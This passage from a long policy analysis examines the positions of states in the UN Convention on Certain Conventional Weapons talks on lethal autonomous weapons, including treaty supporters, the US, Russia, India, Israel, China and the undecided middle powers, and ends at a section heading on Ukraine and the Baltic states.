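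Austria and Ireland also want a new protocol, though their reasons are less strictly legal. Austria called the task "a legal, ethical, and moral imperative" and wants the protocol to separate acceptable from unacceptable weapons. Ireland was disappointed that the expert group's final report left out the role of ethical perspectives. Neither asked in September for a general ban on weapons that target people, so states that think ethics matters here can still disagree with the Holy See about what it requires.

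The Philippines asked for negotiations on a binding instrument but did not specify what the instrument should prohibit. Its delegate linked the country's support for the CCW to the Philippine constitution, which renounces war as an instrument of policy, and objected to leaving the subject mainly to the great military powers. This argument about who should write the rules appeals to states that have no such weapons but might one day face them.

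Switzerland is more flexible about legal form. It is aiming for a legally binding instrument in the CCW but is open to combining it with political commitments. Norway also wants room for guidelines. States could put the prohibitions in a protocol and the advice on testing or training in a declaration, which they could revise without ratifying anything. That would partly answer the objection that treaties become outdated. But supporters of a treaty risk seeing reluctant states endorse the declaration and ignore the protocol.

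Pakistan fits none of these descriptions neatly. It signed each of Brazil's statements, and in 2023 it proposed its own outline of a binding instrument. It was also the third most frequent speaker at the March 2026 session, according to Automated Decision Research. Pakistan has nuclear weapons and a powerful rival in India, so its support suggests that weakly armed states are not the only ones that want a treaty.

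The supporters have worked together despite these differences because the joint statements leave most of them for the negotiations. Sri Lanka endorsed the August draft as a basis for a treaty but asked for a ban on targeting people, which the draft lacked. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) records that the campaigners made a similar choice, urging states to adopt the draft "in either its current form or a stronger one". If negotiations opened, the supporters would have to decide whether a protocol without a ban on targeting people was worth having.

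### How the coalition formed

The first governments to take up the issue wanted a ban. Pakistan called for one at the UN Human Rights Council in May 2013, before the CCW talks began, and Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt and the Holy See did the same at the first CCW meeting a year later. In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the CCW negotiate a binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over the weapons' critical functions (selecting and attacking targets), but the parties did not agree to it.

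Only two of the 30 supporters of a ban in Human Rights Watch's 2020 list were European, Austria and the Holy See. Five years later, 19 European states signed Brazil's first statement, though not all of them had come to support a ban. The demand had changed, and a government could now join by supporting negotiations on an instrument without specifying whether it would be legally binding.

The ICRC did much to make this possible. It had long urged states to agree on limits to autonomy, and in May 2021 it recommended new binding rules. Under its two-tier proposal, states that had wanted a complete ban would get prohibitions on unpredictable weapons and on those that target people, while states with advanced armed forces could keep many of their existing weapons.

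More states accepted the two-part structure than agreed on its content. In 2022 Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden proposed their own version, which would have outlawed weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulated the rest. Their prohibition was much narrower than the ICRC's, since few armies want a weapon outside their own chain of command. Brazil's group described the two-tier approach as "widely supported" in 2025, but the agreement was on the outline rather than on what to prohibit.

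Some states that say little in Geneva have joined the call for a treaty at regional meetings. Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Costa Rica in February 2023 and issued the Belén Communiqué, which called for the urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. The Caribbean Community adopted a declaration with the same aim in Trinidad and Tobago that September. Members of the Economic Community of West African States met in Sierra Leone in April 2024 and made a similar call in the Freetown Communiqué.

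These declarations go further than Brazil's statements because they ask outright for binding rules. They carry less weight in the CCW because Nigeria and several Caribbean states do not belong to it. A small foreign ministry can also endorse a regional text without having anyone to follow the subject afterwards. Still, some of these governments stayed involved. Costa Rica and Sierra Leone, which hosted two of the meetings, signed all of Brazil's statements, and Nigeria joined the signatories in November 2025.

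The campaign continued in New York in September 2026, at a forum sponsored by six governments, the ICRC, the UN human rights office and two private organisations. Ministers and UN officials there called on states to start negotiating a binding instrument in November, according to *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, one of the private sponsors. Løvold reported that Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, also spoke in New York that month in favour of rules that preserve "meaningful human control". His support is notable because most of these speeches come from diplomats, who don't have to fight under the rules they propose.

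### What supporters asked of the Review Conference

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. When they repeated the appeal on 25 August 2026, states had not begun to negotiate one. The new appeal was for bans and restrictions but not a blanket ban, according to the Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026). The two also described the expert group's work as "an ideal basis" for negotiations.

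The ICRC called the final report, which the group adopted ten days later, a missed opportunity. Its delegate said on 8 September that the report mostly recalled general principles and did not turn them into specific guidance for the people who develop and use the weapons. The ICRC still advised states to negotiate. It wanted the November conference to launch talks on a new CCW protocol, and it wanted the negotiators to take up the two prohibitions it had proposed in 2021, neither of which was in the final report. The delegate made clear that the group's mandate was finished and that nobody needed another round of discussion.

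This advice is risky because the states that had weakened the report would also take part in the negotiations, and under the consensus rule they could weaken a protocol in the same way. But the ICRC's alternative was to wait for a better starting text, and after three years of drafting it had little reason to expect one.

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama turned the demand into a formal proposal. They asked for a group, open to all parties, that would negotiate a protocol over 25 days in 2027 and submit a draft to that year's annual meeting. The old expert group had only slightly more days than that in three years. The seven didn't specify any prohibitions, but asking for a protocol committed them to binding rules, which Brazil's larger group had not done. Belgium joined the proposal even though in September it had presented a deliberately neutral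 paper on the options for the next mandate, written with France, Germany and Singapore. Those three states did not join.

The supporters had said less about what to do if a single state blocked it. Brazil told the September meeting that just continuing the old discussions would be unacceptable, and that the search for rules in the CCW could not go on indefinitely. Panama suggested cutting any renewed discussion group to five days a year. Panama and Palestine also pointed to Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a special conference to consider a new protocol. The 70 parties that had said they were ready to negotiate would in theory be enough to call one. But the conference would probably work by consensus, so a single objector might still block a result.

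## Why do the United States, Russia, India and Israel resist binding rules?

Any party to the CCW can block a protocol on autonomous weapons, and the United States, Russia, India and Israel are among the most likely to do so. On 8 September 2026 all four praised the convention and welcomed the expert group's report, but none asked for treaty negotiations. Turkey also had reservations about the report. The four resist binding rules for different reasons, however, and would probably accept different outcomes.

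The table applies the strict coding rule to what each government has said or written since 2024.

| Variable | United States | Russia | India | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is new law needed? | Existing law needs clarifying | No | Not stated | Not stated |
| Legal form | Non-binding | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Next mandate | Elaborate | Discuss | Discuss | Discuss |
| What to prohibit | Weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Nothing new | Weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Not stated |
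| Forum | CCW only | CCW only | CCW only | CCW preferred |

The table lists no legal form for Russia because Russia hasn't asked for an instrument of any kind. Israel has said so little that most of its column is empty.

### Russia

Russia holds that existing law covers autonomous weapons completely. Its stance still rests on the 2019 guiding principles and a working paper it gave the expert group in March 2024, according to the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026). Also in 2024, Russia argued to the UN Secretary-General that humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks with any weapon, and that the official who assigns the weapon its mission and orders its use is responsible for the result. Russia also does not accept that the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience can justify a ban by themselves. This is in effect its answer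 to states that would object to a machine selecting people to kill even if it made no mistakes.

Russia calls human control an important constraint and lists ways to exercise it, such as limits on targets, duration and area, realistic testing, and the ability to switch the weapon off. The ICRC wants to make several of these limits obligatory, whereas Russia would let each state choose from the list. Russia also dismisses "meaningful human control" as a political phrase unrelated to law. So Russia and the ICRC disagree more about who decides how much control is enough than about what control consists of.

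Russia's proposed definition would cover very few weapons. It describes an unmanned system "other than ordnance" that carries out its missions without any operator involvement. Read literally, this excludes missiles and probably loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find something to attack. Russia also says that an operator or a higher-level control system should be able to intervene, so a weapon designed to allow this might fall outside Russia's definition.

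Russia argues on military grounds that autonomous weapons can reduce errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state and by his "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes". Fear and exhaustion do lead soldiers to shoot the wrong people. But a soldier's moral attitudes may also be why he refuses an unlawful order, and replacing him with a machine that has none would remove that check too.

The Lieber Institute's article compares this claim with the war in Ukraine, where civilian casualties from short-range drones rose by 120% in 2025, to 577 killed and 3,288 injured. Some Russian drones trail a fibre-optic cable that makes them resistant to jamming. Their pilots keep control throughout the flight, and some have used that control to hunt civilians. Because these drones have pilots, the figures are weak evidence of whether an autonomous weapon would make fewer errors. They do suggest that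 precision and human control don't protect civilians from an attacker who wants to hit them. A treaty requiring human control would not have prevented those attacks.

Russia's delegate said on 8 September that it wants the expert group to "remain a forum for discussions", according to the United Nations transcript. In 2024 Russia called even talks aimed at "rules of behaviour" premature, so it might not accept a non-binding declaration either. It insists on keeping the talks in the CCW, where nothing can pass without its consent, and it voted against the General Assembly's 2024 resolution, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024).

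Russia makes similar arguments about weapons unrelated to autonomy. In a paper for the CCW's annual meeting, Russia (2024) opposed revising the protocol on incendiary weapons and said that existing law dealt sufficiently with explosive weapons in densely populated areas. A general dislike of new limits therefore probably explains a good deal of its position on autonomous weapons. Still, Russia joined the consensus on the September report, and in November it did not formally object when the Review Conference agreed that states should elaborate an instrument.

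### The United States

The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a working paper for the expert group's first session, called the law of war a "robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. The United States still holds this view, but it now wants states to say much more about how the law applies. In 2022 it proposed principles and good practices with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. A year later the six and Poland proposed draft articles. By 2025 Czechia and the three Baltic states had joined them, according to Reaching Critical Will's list of papers.

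The United States described the draft articles in its 2024 submission to the Secretary-General. The articles first prohibit designing an autonomous weapon to target civilians, to cause excessive civilian harm every time it attacks, or to carry out attacks for which its commanders and operators would not be responsible. Existing law already forbids using such weapons. The articles go further by explaining when a soldier may rely on a weapon to choose targets. The soldier must act in good faith and with due diligence, and whether this reliance is lawful may depend on how well the weapon is likely to perform, what alternatives there are and how urgent the situation is.

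A warship's crew can easily defend letting its defence system fire at incoming missiles, because the crew knows how the system performs, no sailor could aim as fast, and there are only seconds to act. A patrol that sends a drone to pick out fighters in a market has a much weaker case if it has time to watch the market first and doesn't know how often the drone mistakes traders for fighters. The test gives sensible results at these extremes, but it sets no standard for how reliable the drone would have to be, so two armies could apply it honestly and disagree.

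The American military argument is about precision as well as speed. The United States warned in 2024 that new bans could hold back "smart" weapons and leave armies with "dumb" ones that endanger civilians more. This is a serious objection to banning all autonomous weapons, as Cuba wants. It is weaker against the two-tier plans, which would leave many precise weapons legal. But a ban on targeting people could rule out a weapon that distinguished fighters from civilians better than soldiers do.

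The submission relies heavily on evidence from air and missile defences such as the Patriot and the Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. It says that decades of use have brought neither legal controversy nor the escalation that critics fear. It adds that automatic defences may even calm a crisis, because a government that has stopped an attack has more time to decide how to respond. This is good evidence about missile defences, but it applies poorly to weapons that search a town for people.

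Until recently the United States avoided the phrase "human control" and spoke instead of "human judgment". It explained in its submission that an operator may control every function of a weapon yet exercise almost no judgment, if he only presses a button whenever the machine recommends a strike. Automation may also reduce an operator's control but improve his judgment, by freeing him from routine tasks and giving him more time to think.

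In the Gaza war, Israel's Lavender system proposed people as targets, and operators often spent about twenty seconds on each before authorising a strike, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because people approved the attacks. A rule that required only human approval would therefore have allowed this practice, while a rule that required real judgement might not have. The American standard asks for "appropriate" levels of judgement, but the state using the weapon decides what is appropriate.

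In March 2026 the American delegation again rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, the Lieber Institute reports. Six months later it accepted a text that mentions both control and human judgement, and called those paragraphs a critical advance, but its position on the treaty had not changed.

For the next stage, the United States asked on 8 September for a mandate of several years, with more sessions each year and subgroups on particular legal or technical questions. It wanted the group to explain in more detail how the law applies, and it wanted states to exchange national practice voluntarily. The "instrument" it spoke of developing would be non-binding. It insists that the CCW be the main forum. In 2024 it thought that the General Assembly and regional conferences could help build common understanding, but its vote in the Assembly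 has since changed.

### The Pentagon's directive

American diplomats often cite the Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09, as evidence that a state can regulate these weapons without a treaty. The directive, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, does not ban autonomous weapons. With some exceptions, senior officials must approve each one before formal development starts and again before the armed forces field it. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt to it. Its design must also allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", the phrase American diplomats have since used in Geneva.

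These rules are demanding, and some go beyond what humanitarian law requires, but they are easy to change. In a memorandum on 5 June 2026, the president told the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The memorandum's aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how he would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement.

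The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions. The deadline was 3 September, one day before the expert group finished its work in Geneva, so the Pentagon may since have replaced the 2023 text. If it has, the secretary must explain the change to the defence committees in Congress within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. He must also report to them every year until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed.

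The Pentagon is also reorganising for these weapons. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that guidance setting deadlines for it followed two months later. None of this changes the law of war, which binds American forces whatever the directive says. But it shows what other states would rely on if they accepted national policy in place of a treaty. Foreign governments have no say over changes to the directive, although Congress has some.

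### India

India's case begins with technology more than with law. India's *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), a working paper for the expert group, calls technology "value-neutral" and warns against stigmatising it over possible misuse. It says states should regulate how armed forces use these weapons and the effects of that use, not the underlying technology. It also makes the familiar military argument that greater precision could reduce civilian deaths.

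The ban on blinding lasers let armies keep their laser rangefinders, which is some reason to doubt that a protocol on autonomous weapons would stigmatise technology. But the software that recognises a vehicle for a weapon may be almost the same as the software that does so for a delivery robot, and blinding lasers had no such close civilian equivalent. India is particularly concerned about restrictions on access to technology for peaceful and developmental purposes. Algeria, speaking for the African parties, raised a related worry about military purchases, but those parties were still ready to negotiate.

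India does support one prohibition, on the use of fully autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Beyond that, it wants to regulate only a small group of weapons. It would exclude uncrewed vehicles and any weapon already in service that has a human "in the loop", who approves each attack, or "on the loop", who supervises and can stop it. It would also regulate only weapons designed for use against people, because it thinks the main ethical question is whether to delegate life-and-death decisions to machines. The ICRC and the Holy See have much the same concern but conclude that states should ban such weapons.

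Each state would then apply the rules "in accordance with national policies and requirements". Testing standards, automatic shutdown features and exchanges of information would be voluntary.

India warned against parallel rules in September 2026 and also said that states live in "different security realities", without specifying which security problems it had in mind. The 2025 paper calls for holding governments accountable for helping terrorists obtain these weapons, which is presumably aimed at Pakistan. But Pakistan wants a treaty, so its rivalry with India doesn't by itself explain why India resists one.

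India's record on landmines suggests it might well accept a binding protocol that limited the use of autonomous weapons but let India keep them. On 7 September, according to the United Nations transcript, its delegate praised the CCW's amended protocol on mines, which is binding, for balancing humanitarian concerns with the defence needs of states with long borders. India has stopped producing anti-personnel mines that detectors cannot find and has made its existing ones detectable, but the protocol still lets it use mines. For now, India wants the expert group to keep deliberating within the CCW, with enough time, and to compare how states apply what they have agreed.

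### Israel

Israel's delegate made no legal or military argument in his short statement on 8 September. He called the CCW the most appropriate forum and said Israel was ready to continue the discussion under whatever mandate the parties chose in November. His only firm point was that the expert group's report did not prejudge the nature of the elements it contained and "should be viewed as such".

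Israel's reading is accurate, since the 2023 mandate used almost the same words. Treaty supporters wanted to treat the report as the first draft of a protocol, but that reading allows the same text to become a declaration or lead to nothing at all. A state that relies on procedure also avoids having to defend a legal position that its opponents could challenge.

Others have suggested a commercial motive. Palestine told the September meeting that states develop and test such technologies on the people of the Global South, including Palestinians, and then sell them as "battle-tested". If Israeli companies profit this way, Israel has a reason to avoid new limits. But the charge comes from Israel's opponent in a war, and even if true, it wouldn't prove that sales determine what Israel says in Geneva.

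### Is existing law enough?

The claim that existing law is enough is strongest on responsibility, because the law binds whoever uses the weapon. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a crowded street with no idea what it will attack already breaks the law, and prosecuting him requires no new protocol. The United States adds that a weapon that automatically records its actions could make an investigation easier. ICRC (2025), a position paper from the main advocate of new rules, also applies the existing rules to autonomous weapons and describes them as "technology neutral".

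The four governments' own papers support Austria's reply that states will read the rules differently. The United States classes the Phalanx as an autonomous weapon even when an operator supervises it and can override it. India would leave the same gun out of any framework because a person is on the loop, and it would not count as an autonomous weapon under Russia's definition either. These differences in definition don't matter, as the United States could argue, because humanitarian law applies to every weapon whatever its name. But the papers also differ on substance. The United States offers a test of good faith and due diligence, while Russia and India leave the amount of control largely to each state.

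Autonomy makes disagreements over excessive civilian harm more serious. Armies also disagree about how much harm is excessive when a pilot drops a bomb, and few people conclude that bombing needs its own treaty. But a pilot who sees children near the target can abandon the attack, even if his commander took a loose view of the law. An autonomous weapon may apply the commander's assumptions to targets that no person has looked at, and a force that deploys a thousand such weapons repeats any error in those assumptions in all of them.

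Existing law has also been easier to follow because armed forces have limited where they use autonomous weapons and against what. ICRC (2026) reports that they are loosening these limits, and that swarms and AI in targeting add to the risk. If so, the decades of uncontroversial missile defence that the United States cites are becoming a less useful guide.

A treaty would narrow the differences in how states interpret the principle of distinction only if it settled specifics, such as how long a weapon may search for targets unsupervised. One that merely repeated the principle would leave those differences in place. A non-binding text could contain the same details, and states might agree on it sooner, but a government could abandon it as easily as the Pentagon can rewrite its directive.

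The United States can ask to clarify the law without conceding that there is a gap in it, though critics sometimes suggest otherwise. A rule can apply to a case without making the answer obvious. For example, states that have joined Additional Protocol I must review every new weapon. If an army installs software that lets an approved weapon recognise trucks as well as tanks, lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether it is now a new weapon that must be reviewed. In September 2026 the United States named the review of modified weapons as a question the group had not had time to settle.

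The United States concedes that the law is uncertain, which can be nearly as bad as a gap in the law for the people who use the weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, Belgium told the expert group in March 2026 that its commanders needed a clear framework because they would be held accountable if something went wrong, and that its defence industry and scientists wanted guidance for the same reason. Russia avoids the concession by denying that the law needs adapting at all, but this leaves it with little to offer Belgium's commanders except the advice that each state should decide for itself.

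The American plan in 2024 was to clarify the law first and then see whether any gaps remained, which is a sensible order. But the United States had said in 2017 that the law was adequate, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was too early to negotiate because states still disagreed about what the problem was, and asked in 2026 for several more years. Campaigners at Reaching Critical Will had already concluded in *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 1* that a handful of states never intended to allow negotiations in the CCW. The American statements don't prove that, but the United States could do much to ease the suspicion by saying what kind of finding would persuade it that the law has a gap.

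## Where do China and the states in the middle stand?

China has called for a ban on autonomous weapons, which two other major military powers, the United States and Russia, have not. But it defines these weapons so narrowly that the ban might not cover any that a military would want. France, Germany, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore support further work on an instrument without insisting on its legal form. They differ mainly over how soon to negotiate and how much agreement they need first.

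### China's ban on use

China first backed a binding protocol on the use of autonomous weapons, similar to the one on blinding lasers, in *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016), its paper for the CCW's Fifth Review Conference. On 13 April 2018, at the end of a session of the expert group, it went further and said it wanted to negotiate a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. The delegation told campaigners that the ban would cover use but not development or production, as Wareham (2018) recorded in *Report on Activities*. In the same session, the United States, Russia, Israel, France and Britain rejected any new law.

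A ban on use alone can matter. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas but let states keep making it, and the main European armies did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. But fear of retaliation probably explains much of that restraint, and it gave every army a reason to keep stocks of gas. A use-only ban on autonomous weapons would be even easier to abandon, because an army could train with a drone under human control and switch to autonomous attacks by changing a setting.

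### What China's five criteria would prohibit

In April 2018 China also listed five features that define a lethal autonomous weapon. Its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) repeats them and divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. The table applies the five features to a drone that circles an area looking for vehicles and has a radio link for calling off the attack, and to an anti-radiation missile, which nobody can recall after launch.

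| Feature of an unacceptable weapon | What China means by it | Drone | Missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Arguably | Yes |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | No | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No | No |
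| Evolution | It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No | No |

China proposed a legal instrument against weapons with all five features in its 2018 definition, so a weapon lacking any one of them would not be covered. A covered weapon would have to kill indiscriminately, and humanitarian law already forbids using such a weapon. It would also have to be impossible to stop and able to teach itself things its makers did not expect, which few commanders would want. Kania (2018) pointed out in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that even a highly autonomous weapon would fall outside the definition if it could tell lawful targets from unlawful ones or had a failsafe for shutting it down.

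The second category is more demanding than the first. An acceptable weapon must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend it at any time. The anti-radiation missile does not meet these requirements, so it fits neither category. A drone could also fit neither if an enemy jammed its radio link. China did not explain what rules would apply to such weapons, which include many of those that states disagree about.

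For acceptable weapons, China wanted each country to choose its own measures "based on their own national situation", a position close to Russia's and India's. It still supported a few common expectations, including systematic training for the people who develop and use the weapons. It also asked states to show more self-restraint in research and development, but warned that general prohibitions might undermine legitimate defence.

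### What China said in 2025 and 2026

China has said less about a ban since then. In a paper for the CCW's annual meeting in November 2025, China (2025) called the convention the most appropriate forum and supported continued discussions in the expert group. The paper is mostly about landmines and the convention in general, and it mentions neither a ban nor a binding instrument.

At the preparatory meeting on 7 September 2026, China said it favoured new rules for emerging technologies and hoped for a "commonly acceptable plan of work", according to the UN transcript. The next day its delegate supported the "continuous development of rules" within the convention and asked for a mandate that every party could accept. He did not say whether the rules should be binding or what they should prohibit.

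These remarks separate China from Russia, which opposes additional restrictions. China's silence about a ban is harder to interpret, since a delegate with a few minutes to speak cannot restate every earlier position. But the conference that could have opened treaty negotiations was ten weeks away, and a government eager for a ban would probably have mentioned one. China would probably accept a mandate that other states had agreed on, without putting much effort into getting a stronger one.

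### Strategic ambiguity or a narrow offer?

Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, thought the 2018 position was strategically ambiguous, so that China could sound sympathetic to the campaign for a ban while keeping its freedom to build the weapons. On the day China announced its support for a ban, its air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous swarms of drones. A Chinese military dictionary from 2011 defined an AI weapon much more broadly than the diplomats did, as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys targets. Kania suggested that China might be trying to put pressure on the United States and other democracies, where public opinion matters more.

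Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The drone contest did not contradict China's position, since the delegation had openly excluded development from the ban. The dictionary entry described a kind of technology, and its editors were not proposing to outlaw it. China's own diplomacy better supports the idea that it wanted to pressure rivals. In December 2021 its disarmament ambassador, Li Song, called for restraint in developing AI weapons by "countries, especially great powers", and opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority", the South China Morning Post reported.

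China may instead have made a real offer with a narrow scope. *China's position on autonomous weapons* interprets the five features in the 2018 paper as a definition for a binding instrument that China still wanted. Kania had noticed that the 2018 paper no longer endorsed a protocol, but China proposed a legal instrument again in 2022, this time without explicitly limiting it to the use of such weapons. China also has a reason to be sincere. According to Kania, its military command is highly centralised and hesitates to give even human officers much autonomy. A ruling party that relies on the army's obedience would have little use for a weapon that ignores orders and changes its own behaviour.

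Both explanations predict the same conduct as long as other states prevent negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the November outcome to American and Russian opposition, so China has not had to accept or refuse a draft ban. Negotiators could learn more by asking China to drop one of the five features. If China agreed to ban every autonomous weapon that nobody can stop, whether or not the weapon learns, it would give up something that armies use.

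### Six states that leave the form open

The other six states also avoided insisting on a treaty in September 2026, but they have worked with different partners. The table shows what each state asked for alongside two documents from 2025: the statement that Brazil read for 42 states ready to negotiate, and the draft articles that the United States proposed with ten other states.

| State | Mandate it asked for in September 2026 | Signed Brazil's statement | Joined the American draft |
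|---|---|---|---|
| France | One that builds on the expert group's report, possibly to negotiate | Yes | No |
| Germany | One that deepens work on a "meaningful instrument" | Yes | No |
| Britain | One that builds on the report and commands broad support | No | Yes |
| Japan | More substantive discussion, leading to rules by consensus | No | Yes |
| South Korea | Further discussions that include all major states | No | Yes |
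| Singapore | Undecided, perhaps more detailed expert work | No | No |

France and Germany have moved furthest. France was among the five states that rejected new law in April 2018. That September, Germany's foreign minister asked the General Assembly to support "our initiative to ban fully autonomous weapons". According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN head calls for a ban*, his officials then said Germany was not pursuing a ban for the time being and wanted a political declaration with France "as a first step".

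France and Germany next joined five other states in submitting the two-tier proposal (Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden, 2022). In 2024 France, Germany and Norway wrote another paper with Bulgaria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. All eleven states then submitted the 2025 paper on the "human element" together. Ten of them endorsed Brazil's call for negotiations. The Netherlands did not, presumably because its ambassador was chairing the expert group. France and Germany therefore helped build a European group that accepts both prohibitions and negotiations, although not all its members have committed to a treaty.

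On 7 September, France asked for a mandate "to discuss a future instrument". A day later its delegate said this could be a mandate to negotiate one, but that France would work towards whatever mandate could win consensus. He also listed questions experts still had to settle, including how to review modified weapons, how far a weapon may change the parameters of its own mission, and how to test it. The United States also raised the question of reviewing modified weapons, but used it to argue for several more years of expert work, while France considered the unfinished work compatible with negotiations.

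Germany did not ask for negotiations, although it had signed Brazil's statement. Its delegate said Germany had wanted more in the expert group's report, but after "a few nights rest" he considered it an excellent result, given the many ways the talks could have failed. Germany seems to care more about keeping every party in the process than about the wording of the next mandate.

Britain has been closer to the United States since the talks began to focus on an instrument. According to UNODA, in 2022 it joined the American proposal for principles and good practices and proposed its own document on how humanitarian law applies to these weapons. On 8 September it wanted to "preserve the consensus achieved last week" and asked that any future process draw on legal, military and technical expertise. Britain did not oppose anything the treaty supporters had requested, but a mandate that preserves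 the consensus cannot go further than both Russia and the United States will allow.

Japan went slightly further than Britain, because it spoke of working "toward developing rules". It wanted these rules to be universal and effective, and stressed that the CCW's 128 parties include the "major players". South Korea's main point was that all major states should be included, and it warned that separate international efforts would undermine one another. Both countries depend on the United States for defence and face nuclear-armed neighbours, which may explain their caution, but neither gave this as a reason in September.

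### The four-state options paper

Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore tried to help the undecided states by setting out the choices in a paper, *Avenues to address lethal autonomous weapon systems*, which they submitted to the September meeting. Belgium presented it on 7 September. Belgium said the paper covered possible decisions on the next mandate and different kinds of instrument, and that the four sponsors were not recommending any of them.

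The paper's options ranged from continuing the expert group's deliberations to calling a special conference under Article 8 of the convention. Delegates at Belgium's lunchtime event also discussed a new mandate for more detailed legal, operational and technical work. The sponsors left out every option outside the CCW, including negotiations under the General Assembly. That made the paper acceptable to states that want to keep the subject in Geneva, but it also excluded the most obvious alternative if one party blocked all the options it listed.

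Treaty supporters made the most use of the paper. Brazil cited the option of continuing the old deliberations to rule it out. Panama took up Article 8. New Zealand called the paper a useful basis for discussion and repeated that the next step was to negotiate. Ireland welcomed the chance to study the options but said that neither renewing the old mandate nor more conceptual discussion was appropriate. The United States, Russia, India, China, Britain, Japan and South Korea did not mention the paper in either debate.

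Belgium was less neutral than the paper it presented. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that in March Belgium warned the expert group against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree" and said the group had to produce something with a real-world effect. Consistent with that position, it joined six treaty supporters in October in proposing a protocol. Singapore, by contrast, argued in the September debate that a treaty might be premature.

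### Would a treaty work without the major powers?

Singapore told the meeting that many people would consider a binding instrument the "gold standard", but argued that a treaty is effective only if it binds the states with significant capabilities to develop and operate autonomous weapons. Those states will not join a treaty they consider premature, so it would bind governments that have few of these weapons. Singapore therefore wanted to resolve the main disagreements about the technology first, and thought more detailed expert work might help.

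Supporters of a treaty can reply that several disarmament treaties began without the major powers. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) drew on this history to urge states to stop waiting for the CCW and negotiate elsewhere. The best-known example is the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The CCW had agreed only to restrict these mines, so Canada and its partners negotiated a ban outside it, without the consensus rule. The United States, Russia, China and India stayed out, yet 122 states signed within two days. States negotiated the 2008 ban on cluster munitions in a similar way after the CCW had again failed to agree on a ban. The same four powers did not join that treaty either.

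The mine treaty also influenced some governments that never joined. Legal exports of anti-personnel mines almost stopped, and the United States adopted policies in 2014 and 2022 that limited its use of these mines to the Korean peninsula. The treaty would hardly count as effective under Singapore's test. That seems too harsh, because much of the harm came from ordinary armies whose governments were willing to give up mines.

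The influence on outsiders was fragile, however. A new American administration cancelled the 2014 policy in 2020, and in 2024 the United States agreed to supply Ukraine with anti-personnel mines. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined. So even committed members may leave if a hostile neighbour keeps the weapon and they come to believe they need it too.

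Autonomous weapons fit this history less well than mines do, because the major powers already depended little on anti-personnel mines when the treaty opened, whereas they are now investing heavily in autonomy. Enemy jamming adds to the demand, since a drone that can finish its attack without a radio link remains useful when remotely piloted ones fail. Governments are also harder to shame for using autonomy, because investigators can identify a mine from its fragments but may be unable to tell from a drone's wreckage whether a person or software chose the target.

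Part of the reply still holds, because many states besides the major powers may soon have autonomous weapons. Drones are much cheaper than warships or fighter aircraft, and software spreads easily. A treaty that bound a hundred of these states would then restrain governments that had something to give up. Alliances with states outside the treaty need not keep them from joining, since the cluster munitions convention explicitly allows its members to take part in military operations with states that have not joined.

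Singapore's argument also has a practical weakness, because it does not specify how many of the capable states must be ready to join, or how long the others should wait for them. If all of them must be ready, any one can postpone a treaty indefinitely by remaining unconvinced, even outside the CCW. The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons suggests a less demanding test. France and China, which both had nuclear weapons, did not join until 1992, but the United States and the Soviet Union had supported the treaty from the start. An autonomous weapons treaty that included one or two of the leading developers might attract the rest in the same way. None of the leading developers has yet offered to go first, unless China's narrow ban counts as an offer.

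### Ukraine, Poland and the Baltic states

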